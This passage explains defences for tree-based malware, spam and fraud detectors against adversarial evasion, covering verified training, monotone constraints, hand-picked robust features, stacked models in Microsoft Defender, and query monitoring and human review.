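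To train such a model, the program adds a tree and then searches for a pair of inputs that breaks one of the required properties. If it finds one, it adjusts the model to rule that pair out and searches again, adding the next tree only when no such pair exists. The resulting model is a set of if-then rules, a slightly more general form than ordinary trees.

The researchers tested the method on web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers, on Twitter spam accounts and on Twitter spam links. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

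| Detector | Ordinary XGBoost | Monotone XGBoost | All chosen properties together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining pages | 100%, 0.3% | 99.8%, 0.3% | 100%, 3.2% |
| Spam accounts | 87.0%, 2.3% | 86.7%, 2.7% | 81.6%, 2.4% |
| Spam links | 99.0%, 1.5% | 99.4%, 1.7% | Not tested |

Requiring several properties at once lowered the account detector's detection rate by 5.4 points and increased the mining detector's false alarms tenfold. Training took a median of 29 hours for the account models and three days for the link models, while ordinary XGBoost took one minute. None of these models used more than ten rounds of boosting, so it is unclear whether the method could handle a fraud model with hundreds of trees.

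### Monotone constraints

The middle column of that table shows a much cheaper kind of guarantee. In a monotone model, the score can move in only one direction as a chosen feature rises. If the score may only increase, then

x ≤ x′ implies score(x) ≤ score(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no constrained feature is lower in x′ than in x and all the other features are equal.

XGBoost enforces this while it grows each tree. It rejects a split on a constrained feature if the side with lower values would get the higher score. It then sets upper and lower limits on the scores in each branch so that later splits can't undo the order. Since the constraint holds for every tree, it also holds for their sum. A monotone constraint would have ruled out the fourth tree in the earlier glitch example.

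A model whose score never falls when a feature value rises suits malware detection because attackers can add harmless content to a program far more easily than they can remove the malicious code. If adding content also never lowers a feature value, it can't lower the score, however much the attacker adds and even if they know every split point.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied this idea to more than a million programs from VirusTotal. They first had to find features that attackers can't easily lower, and kept 8 of 13 categories at least in part. They dropped network addresses, for example, because malware authors can simply use a different server. Other features needed redesigning:

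- **Packers.** An attacker can easily switch from one packer to another, which would lower the first packer's feature. The researchers replaced the separate features with a single one for whether the file uses any packer at all.
- **Imports.** A program can list a library in its file or load it while running. The researchers counted both as the same feature, so switching between them changes nothing.
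- **Signatures.** The feature is 1 if a particular trusted company has *not* signed the file, since attackers can remove a signature but can rarely get one from Microsoft. The list included only companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs in the training data and no malicious ones.

The study trained its models on scans from before each of five dates and tested them on the scans that followed. The monotone model detected 61.9% of malware on average at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary XGBoost model with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. The gap of about 13 points comes partly from the constraint and partly from losing about half of the features, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

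A combined detector, which flags a file if either the monotone model or the ordinary model does, recovered most of the loss. One version caught about 730 of every 1,000 malicious files, at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone model would catch about 560 of those on its own, and would still catch them after any change that the researchers considered easy. Only the ordinary model would catch the other 170, so an attacker might still get them through.

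The guarantee depends on the researchers' judgement of what is easy for an attacker. Many of their features come from running the program in an isolated environment, and Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can check for this. If the malware then does nothing, its file and registry operations disappear from the record, and the values of those features fall. Incer and colleagues also left poisoning out of their study. The monotone model still went out of date. The March 2013 version's detection rate fell from 57% to 44% by June 2014, and its false positive rate rose.

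Microsoft cited Incer's work when it added its first monotone models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018. These were logistic regressions, not trees. By the following year, Microsoft had three monotone models, including the one mentioned earlier that caught malware every other model missed. Monotone models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs both.

A monotone constraint helps much less against payment fraud. The three-tree model is already monotone in all three features, since its score rises with the amount and the payment rate and falls with the age of the account. The fraudster still evaded it by lowering the amount to 200 and slowing to 3 payments an hour. A fraudster can lower the amount by asking for less money, whereas malware authors find it hard to lower the features that matter. The constraint does ensure that a larger payment never gets a lower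 fraud score than an otherwise identical smaller one, so a fraudster who evades the model by changing only the amount has to steal less.

A monotonic constraint, which lets the score move in only one direction as a feature rises, could help more with features that cost money to improve. Yizheng Chen's group looked at 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers sold for more. They therefore required the spam score to fall or stay level as the number of followers rose, so that a spammer has to pay for more followers to get a lower score from that feature.

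### Features an attacker can't easily lower

Monotone constraints can fail completely if the features don't suit them. Gimenez and colleagues tested boosted trees on EMBER's features and on 40 hand-picked features, chosen because an attacker without the malware's source code would struggle to lower them. These included the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports. In the table, robustness is the share of detected malware that none of the eight attacks got past the model.

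| Features | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 picked by hand | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 picked by hand | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, without features that attacks had lowered | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| EMBER, without features that attacks had lowered | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |

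With all of EMBER's features, the constraint lowered detection and gave no protection, because many of those features are shares rather than counts. Adding content to a file can't lower the count of any byte value, but it raises the share of some values and so lowers the share of others. In the earlier example of a 300-kilobyte file with 900 kilobytes of added content, the share of any byte value missing from the new content would drop to a quarter of what it was.

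The defences in the last two rows use a simple automatic filter. The researchers compared files before and after known attacks and discarded every feature whose value fell in any attack. With the remaining features, ordinary boosted trees lost less than four points of AUC and resisted every attack, which is arguably the best trade-off in the table for a vendor that wants to keep using trees. Retraining on evasions kept a higher AUC of 97.6%, but about 5% of the malware still evaded detection.

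Attacks may still get past a model that scores 100%. With no successful evasions among 200 files, the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, and a new attack might lower features that the old ones left alone. Only the monotone trees with the 40 hand-picked features come with a proof of robustness, and it holds only if the researchers are right about what attackers can do. These trees have an AUC of 76.2%, which is too low for a useful detector.

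Gimenez and colleagues also proved that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone detector working on suitably transformed features. In practice, this suggests combining features that an attacker can swap. If malware replaces one Windows function with a near-identical one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their total stays the same. The researchers built a neural network that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. The network did no better than the filtered trees, with an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%.

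### Stacked models

An operator can also protect a model by combining it with others. Parikh, Stewart and Treit described how Microsoft did this in Defender at the Black Hat security conference in 2018. The first-level models included boosted trees, a random forest and neural networks, which used different features and training data. A second-level model learned how to combine their outputs, a method called stacking.

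In one small attack in Canada, three first-level models gave a file malware probabilities between 0.06 and 0.08, while a fourth gave 0.99. The average of the four is 0.30, but one of the stacked models gave the file a probability of 0.91. Stacking can therefore let one model's correct score outweigh the low scores from several models that an attacker has evaded.

Parikh and colleagues tested the stack by corrupting the output of one first-level model, and it still performed well at a false positive rate of 1%. Adding ten models that gave random answers lowered the true positive rate only from 96.2% to 95.8%. These tests show that the stack can still work when a model is broken. A real attacker would try to make several models wrong at once and in the same direction, which Parikh and colleagues do not report testing. Other evidence suggests that such an attack can work. Most files that evaded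 one of Song's two machine-learning models also evaded the other, and OBELISK's behaviour model added little protection to its trees.

Features that give away the correct answer during testing can also make a stack look better than it is. When Microsoft's team removed such features, the stack's true positive rate fell from 92.2% to 82.0%.

Using varied models did help Microsoft against one real attack. The attackers had generated fake traffic to give a digital certificate a good reputation, apparently after guessing that Defender considered certificates, traffic and timing. Microsoft's team noticed because an unusually large share of traffic went unclassified. It built extra models with other features and used them to filter the fake traffic out of the training data. Parikh and colleagues don't specify which models the attackers misled, if any.

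### Hidden scores, query monitoring and human review

Hiding the model's score is easy, but GAMMA's results against the EMBER model suggest that doing so offers little protection. Telling customers less also makes it harder for them to challenge a wrong refusal.

Monitoring for suspicious queries is more promising where the operator can see them. A bank can look for many similar payments made within a short time, and a cloud service can look for many versions of one file. Parikh and colleagues warn that attackers can test files against a model on their own computer without anyone noticing. Monitoring also can't detect someone who prepares an attack on a surrogate model and submits only the finished file. In the 2020 malware contest, the defence that checked for similar files stopped 77% of submissions, but the winning attackers still got all their files through.

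Human reviewers can use information that the model lacks, for instance by phoning a customer, but they are slow. At five minutes per page, checking the 9,174 uncertain web pages in the phishing study would have taken about 765 hours that month.

Reviewers also rarely see a payment that a fraudster has adjusted until it scores well below the alert threshold. A bank could have staff check a random sample of approved payments, but if one in 10,000 were a disguised fraud, they would have to check an average of 10,000 payments to find the first.
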